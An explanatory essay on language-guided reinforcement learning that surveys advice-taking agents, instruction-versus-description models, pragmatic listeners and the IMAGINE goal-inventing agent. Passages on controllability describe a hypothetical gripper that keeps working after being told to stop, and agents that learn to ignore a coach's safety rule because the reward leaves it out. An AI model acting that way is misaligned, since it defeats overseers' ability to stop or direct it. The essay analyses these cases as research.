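# Steering reinforcement-learning agents through language while they learn

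## What it means to intervene in an agent's learning through language

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward. Most agents learn alone from these rewards. A smaller line of research gives the agent a social partner, a person or a program standing in for one, who talks to it while it learns. The partner may tell the agent what to do (an instruction), what just happened or what is valuable (a description), or what it did wrong and how to change it (a correction). The partner steers the agent if these words change what it goes on to learn.

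Some researchers who build these agents have written that involving people in the learning process should make robots safer and easier to understand, as well as helping them learn faster. The claims about safety and understanding need different evidence from the claim about speed.

### Rewards, policies and goals

An agent might control a simulated gripper on a flat surface with a plant, a lamp and a supply of water. At each step the agent observes the state $s$ (where everything is) and takes an action $a$ (move, grasp or release), and the world changes to a new state $s'$. The reward function $R(s, a, s')$ scores that step, for example 1 if the plant has just grown and 0 otherwise. The policy $\pi$, which training changes, is the rule that maps what the agent observes to its next action. At first the gripper moves aimlessly. Eventually it carries water to the plant by accident and receives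 a reward of 1, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make the actions that led to the reward more likely.

The agent's objective is the total reward over an episode, meaning one attempt from a fresh start to a cut-off. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a constant no greater than 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward for a grown plant ten steps from now is multiplied by about 0.35. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) points out that a standard agent receives rewards for the steps it takes but has no access to the function that produces them. It therefore cannot work out in advance whether an outcome it has never tried would count as success.

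An agent with one reward function learns one task. To teach the same agent several tasks, researchers train a goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(s, g)$, which takes a goal as an input alongside the state. The same gripper can then grow the plant on one attempt and grasp the lamp on the next. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact code for the goal, such as a numerical encoding of the sentence "grasp the lamp", and $R_g$ is a goal-achievement function, which measures progress towards the goal. Language can act on either part of the pair, by giving the agent a new goal or by changing what counts as reaching it.

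### Agents that choose for themselves

In ordinary multi-goal RL, engineers write both the list of goals and the functions that score them. An autotelic agent (from the Greek *auto*, self, and *telos*, end) sets its own goals and judges whether it has reached them. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia et al., 2021) lists three limitations of standard RL that make such agents attractive. The reward fully determines the behaviour, so most agents learn nothing without one. Learning stops once the policy is optimal for a fixed reward. And nobody knows how to write down a space of reward functions that covers everything people do, which an engineer would need to give an agent an unlimited supply of tasks.

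An agent with its own goals may ignore ours. Sigaud and colleagues conclude that a "truly autonomous" agent, one that decides everything alone with no regard for anyone's needs, "would be useless, perhaps even dangerous". A robotic gripper, for example, might keep pushing a lamp around while a plant dies. They propose a weaker form of autonomy, in which the agent still picks its goals and learns from its own signals, but people can influence which goals it is able to represent and how often it picks each one.

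This removes the contradiction in principle, but influencing an agent's list of goals gives a partner much less say in what the agent does at a given moment. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMAGINE, an agent that turns a simulated partner's descriptions into goals of its own. The partner steers by choosing what to describe but, as Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge, offers no incentive to pursue one goal rather than another. *Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a simulated partner that proposes goals, which the agent pursues immediately. Sigaud and colleagues find that unrealistic too. They would like agents that weigh a partner's goals against their own, with some more teachable than others, as children are. But an agent that can refuse a suggestion is a less dependable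 tool, so anyone who wants it to be both autonomous and useful has to decide whether its own goals or its partner's take priority when they conflict.

### Guided play

Sigaud and colleagues turn to research on children for a model of how autonomy and teaching might fit together. In direct instruction, a tutor sets the child's goals step by step. In unassisted discovery, or free play, the child explores alone. In guided play, the child leads and an adult steps in to make the exploration more fruitful. They match direct instruction to interactive RL, where a human teacher drives the learning, and free play to autotelic agents that learn in isolation. They found no counterpart in AI for guided play, although they report that it "is believed to be the most efficient".

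*The Theoretical and Methodological Opportunities Afforded by Guided Play With Young Children* (Yu, Shafto and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which an experimenter showed preschoolers two typical triangles and two odd ones, such as a triangle standing on its point, and asked what made them all the same shape. While the children explored, the experimenter asked questions, encouraged them and gave feedback. These children learned more than children who received a lesson or children who simply played. Yu and colleagues add that the timing and manner of the guidance varied from child to child, so it is hard to say which part helped.

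Much of the theory comes from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. His zone of proximal development is the range of things a learner can do with help but cannot yet do alone. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) summarise his second idea, internalisation, in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*. Adults direct a child's attention, explain things and suggest plans. The child then starts talking itself through tasks aloud in the same way, and in time this talk becomes silent inner speech. For an artificial agent, internalisation means only that outside guidance turns into behaviour that persists when the partner is absent. In Help Me Explore, for example, it means that the agent stores goals it failed to reach with the partner and practises them later.

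*The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) introduced the companion idea of scaffolding, which is temporary support that lets a child finish a task they could not finish alone. Some of that support is intellectual, such as simplifying the task or pointing out its important features, and some is motivational, such as catching the child's interest or keeping frustration down. Later writers combined scaffolding with Vygotsky's zone, though according to Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, the 1976 paper did not cite Vygotsky.

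The evidence that guided play works best is weaker than its reputation. *Can guidance during play enhance children's learning and development in educational contexts?* (Skene, O'Farrelly and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments on children up to the age of eight. Guided play beat free play by 0.68 standard deviations. Its advantage over direct instruction was 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.35, so there may be no overall difference between the two, though guided play did better on some outcomes, including early maths and knowledge of shapes. Skene and colleagues also rated 38 of the 39 studies at high risk of bias.

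One popular rule for scaffolding, to give more help after a failure and less after a success, has fared worse. It rests on a 1978 experiment with eight children in each group. Hendrick reports that a team led by Nienke Smit at Utrecht University repeated the experiment with 285 children and found no benefit over the other teaching methods. Smit cautions against abandoning scaffolding because of this result, and suspects that the three-year-olds' attention played a part.

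The research on children gives agent designers a decent reason to expect that some guidance is better than none. It gives them much less reason to expect that a self-directed agent with a helpful partner will do better than one that simply follows instructions, and evidence for that has to come from experiments on agents.

### How long words last

Talking to an agent does not necessarily change what it has learned. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that improve through feedback in natural language, mostly agents built on language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text). It sorts the methods by when the feedback takes effect, and illustrates the scheme with a coding agent that has to fix a software bug.

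The written report of the fault defines the task, and the project's automated tests determine what counts as success. Tayal and colleagues call the report's language a *grounding signal*. The agent then writes a fix, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Here language is *deliberative feedback*, which improves the current attempt without changing the model. Later, developers may collect the successful and failed attempts and train the model on them. Language is then a *learning signal*, because it has changed the numerical weights that make up the policy, and the change carries over to every later task.

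In the strict sense, language intervenes in an agent's learning only when it changes the trained policy. The stakes are higher with such language because its effects persist. A mistaken hint during one attempt affects only that attempt, but a mistaken lesson stays in the policy after the partner stops talking.

The line is somewhat blurry, as Tayal and colleagues admit. An agent that saves written notes can carry advice from one attempt to the next without any change to its weights. IMAGINE also fits more than one category, because a single description both gives the agent a new goal and supplies training data for the function that judges whether the agent has reached it.

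### The claim about explainable and safer robots

Colas and colleagues write in the IMAGINE paper's impact statement that their work makes it easier for people to intervene in a robot's learning. They believe this is "a key step towards more explainable and safer autonomous robots". Two years later, Akakzia and colleagues used nearly the same words, calling human intervention "crucial in the quest for more explainable and safer autonomous robots".

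Both groups presented this as a belief without measuring it. The IMAGINE experiments measured how often the agent reached its goals, how well it handled goals it had never heard described, and how much it explored. The Help Me Explore experiments measured how often a simulated robot arm arranged five blocks as requested. Neither study used a human partner. In Help Me Explore, the partner gave the agent goals as ready-made symbols that it understood at once, rather than in words. The nearest thing to evidence on explainability is a remark in the IMAGINE paper that the network's attention weights, which show how a sentence directs the agent towards certain features of an object, make its learning more interpretable. Colas and colleagues did not test whether a person could use those weights to predict anything.

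The belief is still reasonable. People can read an agent's goals if it stores them as sentences, and people who cannot program can influence an agent that learns from descriptions. In their 2022 paper on internalisation, Colas and colleagues go further, expecting agents raised among people to pick up human norms and values. They also warn that agents that learn culture from language models may learn the falsehoods and harmful biases those models carry.

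### Three properties and two comparisons

"Explainable and safer" combines several properties, and an agent can have one without the others. *Steerability* is how much a partner's words during training change what the agent learns. *Controllability* is how reliably people can direct, redirect or stop the agent, including after training. *Explainability* is how well people can understand and predict the agent's behaviour and learning from what it shows or says.

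Suppose a partner has spent weeks describing plants to the gripper, and it has become an excellent gardener. This demonstrates steerability, but it doesn't ensure that the gripper will stop when told. If the surface floods and someone tells it to stop, it will keep watering if nothing in its training connects those words to stopping, partly because the earlier teaching succeeded. A conventional factory arm with a fixed program and an emergency switch is the reverse case, since anyone can stop it but nobody can teach it by talking. Readable goals do not guarantee predictable behaviour either. IMAGINE invents new goals by recombining words it has heard, and Colas and colleagues observed it bringing supplies to pieces of furniture to make them grow. A person could understand such a goal without knowing how the agent would act on it.

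To credit any of these properties to language, an experimenter needs a baseline, usually an agent that learns alone. *Language and Experience* (2025) reports such a comparison, in which people and a computational model learned video games with or without advice written by earlier human players. Advice cut the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. It helped most in games with obscure rules or many hazards, and least in games that mainly demanded motor skill. These figures measure the speed of learning, and an agent that learns faster is not necessarily easier to stop or understand.

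The more demanding comparison is with an agent that receives only scalar feedback, a single number such as a score or a thumbs-up. Many training methods deliberately reduce feedback to this form. In their survey, Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods on a scale, from those that keep a written critique whole to those that reduce a judgement to which of two answers is better. The compressed methods are easier to run in bulk, and Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a formal account of when the full text is worth the extra effort. The question matters for safety as much as for speed, because a thumbs-up is human intervention too. If a robot trained on thumbs-ups is just as predictable and easy to redirect as one trained on sentences, those benefits come from the person's attention rather than the words.

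## Choosing what to say: instructions, descriptions and advice

A partner who wants the simulated gripper to look after plants can give an instruction, such as "carry the water to the plant", or a description, such as "growing plants matter more than moving lamps", which doesn't specify an action. The partner has to choose between them, often without knowing what the agent will face next.

Researchers began with the easier case, which is rules about what to do.

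### Advice that the agent can unlearn

In *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, Maclin and Shavlik (1994) trained an agent to play a simple video game using Q-learning, a form of RL in which the agent estimates how much reward will follow each action it could take now. A small neural network produced these estimates. At any point in training, an observer could add advice written in a simple programming language. A lecture on the paper, *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (Nandivada, 2000), reproduces one rule: if an enemy is nearby to the west and an obstacle is nearby to the north, move east and then north.

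The system translated each rule into extra units in the neural network, which raised the estimated value of the advised action whenever the rule's conditions held. Training then continued as before, adjusting the new units along with the old ones. The agent could therefore use its rewards to refine good advice and gradually unlearn advice that was bad.

The experiments used four sets of rules as advice. Agents without advice reached an average total reward of 1.32, and agents with advice reached between 1.72 and 2.01, depending on the set. It made little difference whether the advice arrived at the start or after 2,000 practice games. Nandivada's figures also show that the advice changed what the agents became good at. Agents with rules for eliminating enemies caught 0.44 per game on average, compared with 0.15 for agents without advice. Agents with rules for escaping when surrounded survived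 longest, at 46 actions instead of 33. Each set of rules had its largest effect on the behaviour it addressed, which is a simple form of steerability. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, added that a second round of advice could raise rewards further.

Because few people want to write advice as computer code, Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, built a parser that turned English sentences such as "No one pass to the goalie" into a formal language for coaching simulated football teams. It translated about a third of new sentences perfectly and got most of the rest largely right. In separate experiments, they gave formal rules to three simulated players who were learning to keep the ball away from two opponents.

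For each action, the agent had a learned estimate of how long its team would keep the ball. If a rule applied, the program added 2.0 to the estimate for an action the rule recommended, or subtracted 2.0 for an action it advised against. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule recommends holding the ball, but holding leads to 8 more seconds of possession and passing leads to 9. At first the bonus may make holding look better. But training adjusts the learned part of the estimate until the total matches experience. The learned part for holding settles at 6, which offsets the 2 that the rule still adds, so the total is 8 and the player passes.

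Kuhlmann and colleagues found that players advised to hold the ball when no opponent was within eight metres consistently kept it longer than players without advice. To the researchers' surprise, the advised players did not learn faster. A rule against passing along the edge of the pitch did not consistently help. Players given several rules at once usually did worse than with a single rule, but still better than with none. The researchers suspect that rules recommending different actions cancelled each other out.

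Torrey, Walker and colleagues (2008), in *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning*, made the compromise between advice and experience explicit. Their agent chose its estimates by minimising

$$\text{ModelSize} + C \times \text{DataMisfit} + \mu \times \text{AdviceMisfit}.$$

The first term keeps the estimates simple, and the second and third penalise disagreement with the games played so far and with the advice, respectively. The constants $C$ and $\mu$ set the weight of these two penalties. In another simulated football task, advice about when to shoot made goals more likely for roughly the first 1,750 practice games. After that, agents without the advice had caught up.

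All these methods protect the agent from a bad adviser, because the agent can learn from its rewards that the advice was wrong. This is a weakness if the adviser cares about something the reward leaves out. Suppose a coach doesn't want the ball to hit a spectator and tells players not to pass near the edge, but the reward counts only seconds of possession. If passing near the edge keeps the ball longer, training will push the players to ignore the coach. The players cannot tell whether the rule was a tip for earning more reward or a statement of what the coach wants, because it names only an action.

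### A model of instructions and descriptions

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) models a speaker who knows what is valuable and a listener who must learn what the speaker values. The listener visits a patch of three mushrooms and picks one. Each choice is independent of the others, so the listener never has to plan several steps ahead. This kind of problem is called a contextual bandit.

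There are nine types of mushroom, one for each combination of three colours and three textures. A mushroom's reward is the sum of the values of its features:

$$R(a, w) = w^\top \phi(a)$$

Here $a$ is the choice of a mushroom, $\phi(a)$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which features it has, and $w$ lists the value of each feature. Green is worth +2, blue −2, spotted +1, striped −1, and red and solid 0. A spotted green mushroom therefore earns 3 points and a striped blue one loses 3.

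The simplest listener takes every utterance literally. If the speaker says "take the spotted green mushroom", it takes that mushroom if there is one and otherwise picks at random. If the speaker says "green is +2", the listener rules out every $w$ in which green has another value and averages over the rest. It initially treats all values from −2 to +2 as equally likely, so any feature the speaker hasn't mentioned averages zero. It then picks each mushroom with probability proportional to $\exp(3 \times \text{expected reward})$. In a patch of three mushrooms with one green, the green one has a weight of $e^6$, or about 403, and the others have a weight of 1 each, so the listener picks the green one more than 99% of the time.

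The description is less precise than the instruction. This listener chooses at random between two green mushrooms, even if one is spotted and the other striped. But the description is useful more often. Of the 84 possible patches of three different mushrooms, only 28 contain a spotted green one. Knowing the value of green helps the listener choose in the 63 patches that contain at least one green mushroom and at least one of another colour.

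A helpful speaker has to weigh precision now against usefulness later. Sumers and colleagues define the present utility of an utterance as the reward the listener can expect in the current patch after hearing it. The future utility is the same quantity averaged over all the patches the listener might visit. The speaker tries to maximise

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}$$

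where $H$, the horizon, is the number of choices the listener will make on the strength of that one utterance. At $H = 1$ the speaker is there for the only choice that matters. At $H = 4$ the listener will go on to three more patches that the speaker cannot see. Sumers and colleagues treat the horizon as a measure of the agent's autonomy.

In an invented example of how the formula works, an instruction is worth 2.0 now and 0.3 later, and a description is worth 1.5 now and 0.9 later.

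| Horizon $H$ | Instruction | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.96 |

The instruction wins at $H = 1$. The description is already slightly ahead at $H = 2$, and its lead grows after that.

Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a near-perfect speaker. In one patch, where the best choice was a spotted red mushroom, the speaker with a short horizon told the listener to pick it. With a longer horizon, the speaker warned that blue was bad, and with an even longer one, it said that green was good, although green made no difference to the choice in that patch. At short horizons, instructions had a bigger advantage when patches held more mushrooms, because a fact about one feature is less likely to identify the best of five mushrooms than the best of three.

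### A listener that asks why the speaker said it

Listeners usually infer more than a speaker literally says. If someone says they ate some of the cookies, we assume they did not eat all of them, because they would have said "all" if they had. Linguists call this reasoning pragmatic. A pragmatic listener uses a model of how speakers choose their words to infer what the speaker meant.

The pragmatic listener of Sumers and colleagues works out two things at once, namely what the speaker values and how far ahead the speaker was thinking:

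$$P(w \mid u, s) \propto P(w) \sum_{H} P(H)\,S(u \mid H, w, s)$$

For each possible list of values $w$ and each horizon $H$, the listener calculates $S$, the probability that a speaker with those values and that horizon would have chosen the utterance $u$ in the patch $s$. It multiplies $S$ by the prior probabilities $P(H)$ and $P(w)$, then sums over all horizons. Lists of values that would make a speaker likely to choose the utterance become more probable.

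Suppose a patch contains a spotted red mushroom, a striped red one and a solid blue one, and the speaker says "take the spotted red mushroom". A literal listener learns nothing that would help in a patch without spotted red mushrooms. A pragmatic listener reasons that spots are probably worth more than stripes, since the two red mushrooms differ in nothing else. The use of an instruction also suggests a short horizon, so the listener concludes only that this mushroom was probably the best of the three, not that spotted red mushrooms are the best of all. If the speaker had said "spotted is +1", the listener would have inferred a longer horizon and applied the lesson more widely.

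### What the mushroom guides said

Sumers and colleagues tested the model by having people act as guides for tourists. They recruited 119 participants online and kept the 99 who passed checks on comprehension and attention. Each guide advised 28 imaginary tourists, choosing from menus that offered nine instructions and sixteen descriptions. The guide could see the tourist's first patch and knew whether the tourist would visit zero, one or three more patches.

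The guides produced 2,772 utterances. As the model predicts, they favoured instructions when the tourist had only one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. Most of this shift happened between one patch and two, with a much smaller change between two and four. The guides never saw what the tourists did with their advice, so the shift came from their own sense of what would help.

The researchers then gave the utterances to several simulated listeners. Each listener used the utterance as a starting point and also learned by trial and error over 25 choices. The table shows the average reward per patch each listener could expect from the utterance alone, and its regret, which is the total reward it lost over the 25 choices compared with always picking the best mushroom available.

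| Listener | Reward per patch from the utterance alone | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Learns alone | none | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes $H = 1$ | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes $H = 4$ | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, infers $H$ (latent horizon) | 0.94 | 9.55 |
| Pragmatic, knows $H$ | 0.93 | 9.42 |

A single utterance, chosen from a menu by an untrained guide, cut regret by about a fifth. The literal listener got about three quarters of that reduction, so most of the benefit came from having any advice and a smaller part from interpreting it cleverly. In these patches, picking at random earns 0 on average and picking perfectly earns 1.75, and one utterance brought the best listener a little over halfway between the two.

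Compared with a literal reading, pragmatic reasoning raised the expected reward per patch by 0.42 on instructions but lowered it by 0.07 on descriptions. In the model, the speaker chooses statements for their effect on the listener's choices, even if they are false. It will say that spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1 if the exaggeration leads to better choices. The human guides almost always told the truth, so the pragmatic listener was correcting for exaggeration that was rarely there.

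In 57% of their instructions, the guides named a mushroom that was not the best of the nine types, often because the best one was not in the patch. A literal listener told to take solid green mushrooms keeps taking them wherever it finds them, even after its own experience suggests that spotted green ones are worth more. Kuhlmann's football players had the opposite fault, since they could stop following any instruction that did not increase their reward. The pragmatic listener falls between the two. It treats an instruction as evidence about what the speaker wants, so it can depart from the words while still pursuing the speaker's aims. This makes it a better learner, but a speaker who meant the instruction as an order may object.

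### When the listener misjudges the speaker

A pragmatic listener uses a model of the speaker to interpret what the speaker says. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) examine what happens when that model is wrong, using demonstrations instead of speech. In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and wants to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. It sees a person take the pavement. If the person was just going somewhere, this is weak evidence that the grass is off limits, since they might have taken the pavement anyway. If the person was teaching the robot, it is strong evidence, because a teacher would have crossed the grass to show that it was allowed. A robot that mistakes an ordinary walker for a teacher will therefore become confident that the grass is off limits, even though the walker wasn't trying to tell it so.

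The opposite mistake is to treat a teacher as an ordinary walker, which leads the robot to learn too little. Milli and Dragan prove that this is the safer error. Let $U(\text{person}, \text{robot})$ be the payoff the two share, with each robot labelled by the kind of person it assumes it is watching. Then

$$U(\text{teacher}, \text{teacher}) \ge U(\text{teacher}, \text{ordinary}) \ge U(\text{ordinary}, \text{ordinary}) \ge U(\text{ordinary}, \text{teacher}).$$

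The proof combines three inequalities. The first holds because a robot that expects a teacher responds to teachers as well as any robot can. The second holds because teachers choose behaviour that improves on ordinary behaviour when the robot expects an ordinary person. The third holds because a robot that expects an ordinary person responds to ordinary people as well as any robot can. The result applies to any task in which the person and the robot have the same payoff.

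Milli and Dragan then used the recorded moves of 60 people in a grid game where players lost points on tiles of some colours. Half the players tried to score, and the other half knew that a learner would study their moves. The robot that expected ordinary play inferred which tiles were dangerous at least as well as the robot that expected teaching, even from the players who were trying to teach. One reason is that only 70% of those players fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of an ordinary player. But this variation between people explained only part of the gap. Milli and Dragan also show that a model can predict people's behaviour more accurately and still be worse for inferring what they want, so collecting more data on how people teach may not fix the problem.

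Sumers and colleagues designed their latent-horizon listener partly in answer to this work. It infers how far ahead the speaker is looking from the speaker's choice of words, instead of assuming a horizon. It achieved slightly higher expected reward than a listener given the true horizon, which suggests that the guides did not always think as far ahead as the experiment asked, but its regret was slightly worse. The mushroom data do not support caution as clearly as Milli and Dragan's results do. The listener that assumed the speaker cared only about the current patch earned 0.83, while the listener that assumed a horizon of four earned 0.91. The small loss on descriptions fits Milli and Dragan's warning better, because there the listener misinterpreted speakers who meant exactly what they said.

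### Free speech and longer tasks

The mushroom experiment leaves out much of what makes ordinary teaching difficult. The guides chose from menus, the listener knew in advance what every word meant, and each choice took a single step. Other researchers have relaxed these conditions, but usually not all at once.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues had already let people teach in their own words in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020). Their program measured how positive or negative each comment was, identified which features of the task it was about, and estimated how much the teacher valued each feature. When people taught three versions of the learner live, all three learned successfully, and the pragmatic version came close to human performance.

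Messages that people write in their own words don't divide neatly into instructions and descriptions. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) describes a game in which a user tells an assistant which of three flights to book. For each new set of flights, the assistant must then either choose one or, if it doesn't know enough about the user's preferences, ask for another message. One user wrote "american is the flight that i want" and went on to ask for the cheapest flight with fewer stops. The first part picks out a flight, and perhaps also reveals a liking for the airline, while the rest describes preferences that apply to any set of flights. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) reuses messages from this game, and its method must translate each one into a list of the features that matter to the user before learning from it. The menus in the mushroom experiment made this translation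 unnecessary.

Longer tasks also require planning. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that helps a person with tasks such as fetching keys, opening doors and setting a table in simulated worlds. If the person asks for "the red key" and there are three red keys, CLIPS works out a joint plan for each goal the person might have. A language model then estimates how likely someone with that plan would be to say those words. CLIPS combines this estimate with what the person has done so far, and takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain plausible.

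Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let CLIPS infer the person's plan only from the person's actions and words. If CLIPS also treated its own past actions as evidence, it might infer from having stood still that the person did not need help. CLIPS identified goals more accurately and helped more efficiently than both an assistant that took instructions literally and GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. But it works out what the person wants only in the current task, and does not train a policy that applies what it learned to later tasks.

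The video-game study *Language and Experience* combines free text with tasks that take many steps. Its model keeps a set of candidate theories $T$ about the rules of the game, and updates them with its own experience $E$ and the advice $L$ that an earlier player wrote:

$$P(T \mid E, L) \propto P(E \mid T)\,P(L \mid T)\,P(T)$$

The term $P(L \mid T)$ plays the same role as the speaker model in the mushroom task. A language model estimates how likely a player who believed $T$ would be to write the message $L$. "Avoid yellow" is more likely to come from someone who thinks yellow squares are deadly, so it makes theories with deadly yellow squares more probable. The model's designers gave it a list of possible rule types from which every game could be built, an advantage that a robot in a kitchen would lack.

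The mushroom model leaves out how a game works, but 88% of the messages explained this, for example by saying what one object does to another. Many also explained how to lose (74%) or how to win (64%). In four of the games, warnings about dangers cut deaths by 37% to 67%. The learning model could make little use of people's analogies, or of tips like "take time to look for safe patterns". It learned more from advice written by other copies of itself, which described only the game's rules.

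About one message in nine contained a mistake. In one game, a human player and a run of the model both received a false warning that green blocks were dangerous. Both avoided green blocks completely for the first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times on average. An agent therefore cannot always simply unlearn bad advice. It can discover that an instruction is wrong by trying it, but obeying a false warning prevents the experience that would correct it.

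True advice can also narrow an agent's search. In another experiment, ten generations of the model each played two lives of a game and passed a message to the next. Scores generally rose, but one game had two good strategies and a message could describe only one. Later generations sometimes failed to explore the other, and their scores dropped.

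## Turning a partner's descriptions into goals and rewards

The players in those video games received advice before they acted, but a partner can also wait until the agent has done something and then describe the result. This is easier for the partner, who doesn't need to know in advance what is possible in the agent's world or how its controls work. IMAGINE, the agent that turns descriptions into its own goals, learns this way and never receives instructions or outside rewards. Its partner is a program that produces sentences from a fixed grammar, so the experiments test learning from accurate, complete descriptions, which people often don't give.

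### One training cycle

IMAGINE's world, Playground, is a flat square where a gripper can move, pick up objects and put them down. Each scene contains three objects drawn from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, food and water. Every object is red, green or blue. Animals grow if the gripper brings them food or water, plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows. The agent observes each object's type, colour, position and size, and how these have changed since the episode began, so it can detect growth.

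The partner's sentences use three verbs, "go", "grasp" and "grow", and can describe 256 achievable goals. Colas and colleagues set aside 64 of these goals for testing, and the partner never describes them.

1. The agent picks a goal sentence at random from those it knows, such as "grasp red cat". A neural network called the language encoder turns the sentence into a list of 100 numbers that the policy can use. At the very start the agent knows no sentences, so it gives the policy random numbers instead.
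2. The partner sets up a scene with a red cat and two other objects.
3. The agent acts until the episode ends. Suppose it misses the cat and picks up some red water.
4. The partner says every sentence that is true of the final scene, apart from the test sentences: "you grasp red water", "you grasp any red thing" and so on. The agent drops the word "you" and adds any new sentences to its list of goals.
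5. The agent stores the final scene with a label for each goal it knows: 1 if the partner mentioned it and 0 if not. Every so often, it uses these examples to train the language encoder together with a reward function, which takes a scene and a goal and outputs 1 if the scene satisfies the goal.
6. The agent relabels its past experience. Its failed attempt to grasp the cat was also a successful attempt to grasp red water, so it can replay the episode as if that had been the goal. To find suitable replacements, it runs 40 candidate goals through the reward function, and half the time it favours one that fits the scene.
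7. An RL algorithm updates the policy using the replayed steps and the rewards that the reward function assigns to them.

In an earlier method, *ACTRCE* (2019), a teacher also described what the agent had achieved, but had to provide the reward too. IMAGINE learns to judge success itself, so it can practise without a teacher scoring each attempt, even on goals that nobody has described to it.

### When silence counts as failure

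The labelling rule in step 5 can be written as

$$r(s_T, g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \in D(s_T) \\ 0 & \text{if } g \in G_{\text{known}} \text{ but } g \notin D(s_T) \end{cases}$$

where $s_T$ is the final scene, $D(s_T)$ is the set of sentences the partner used to describe it, and $G_{\text{known}}$ is the set of goals the agent has heard so far. The rule is sound only if the partner mentions everything that is true. Suppose the gripper ends an episode in the top left corner, holding a red cat. A person watching would probably mention the cat and leave out the corner.

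| Known goal | True of the final scene? | Mentioned? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "grasp red cat" | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| "go top left" | Yes | No | 0 |
| "grow red cat" | No | No | 0 |

The second label is false. The agent has stored an example in which being in the top left corner does not count as going there, even though everything the partner said was true.

An occasional omission does little harm because correct labels outweigh it, but frequent omissions are worse. Suppose the partner mentions the corner only 40% of the times the gripper ends up there. A classifier trained on those labels will tend to output about 0.4 for those scenes. IMAGINE's reward function counts a success only when the score is above 0.5, so it would treat every arrival as a failure. The agent would keep choosing "go top left", since it never removes a goal from its list, but would get no reward for reaching it.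 Relabelling would not help, because it uses the same reward function.

IMAGINE treats its partner as if they always describe everything, but people mostly mention what they find interesting. The listener misjudges the speaker here too, as when the robot mistook an ordinary walker for a teacher.

The agent learns from the partner's silence only about sentences the partner has used before. It stores no labels for sentences it has never heard, so it doesn't learn to treat the 64 test goals as failures.

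Colas and colleagues tested a less thorough partner, which gave one true description and one false one per episode and said which was which. With this partner, agents that invented goals did about as well on the test goals as agents that had the full partner but did not invent goals. But because this partner stated its negative examples, the agent did not have to infer them from what the partner left unsaid. The experiment therefore shows that IMAGINE can learn from fewer descriptions, but not how much a forgetful partner would harm its learning.

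### Inventing goals by swapping words

So far, the agent can only pursue goals that its partner has described. To invent new ones, it looks for pairs of known sentences that differ by one word and treats those two words as interchangeable. "Grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" differ only in the verb, so "grasp" and "grow" become interchangeable. The partner has also described "grasp green tree", so the agent swaps the verb to get "grow green tree", a goal the partner has never mentioned.

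The method doesn't take the meanings of words into account. When applied to all the partner's sentences, it produces 136 new ones. Of these, 56 are among the test goals, about a dozen are ungrammatical, such as "go bottom top", and the rest are grammatical but impossible, such as "grow red lamp". Colas and colleagues report that 45% of the goals are achievable, although their counts give 41% (56 of 136). The method misses only the eight test goals that contain the word "flower", which the partner never says.

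An invented goal is useful only if the agent can tell when it has reached it. The partner describes animals growing but never plants, but if the reward function has learned to recognise growth from animals, it may also recognise a growing tree. Before the agent started inventing goals, it brought food and water to plants about equally often, as it would for animals. After it began practising goals like "grow green tree", the reward function rewarded it only when the plant grew, and the agent gradually shifted to water. Nobody told the agent that plants need water, though the partner made it easier to discover by putting water in the scene whenever the goal was to grow a plant.

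Colas and colleagues trained ten copies of the agent, each from a different random seed. On goals the partner had described, the agents succeeded 95% of the time in new scenes. On the test goals, the average success rate was 76% for agents that invented goals and 51% for agents that did not. By the supplement's count, 44 of the 64 test goals involve growing plants, so the average mostly reflects whether the agents learned to water plants and is weaker evidence about language in general.

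The researchers also replaced the word-swapping method with other sources of invented goals.

| Source of invented goals | Test goals covered | Invented goals achievable | Significant gain on test goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word swapping | 87% | 45% | Yes |
| Every test goal and nothing else | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Half of the word-swapped goals | 44% | 45% | Yes |
| Word swapping plus extra nonsense | 87% | 30% | No |
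| Random strings of words | About 0% | About 0% | No |

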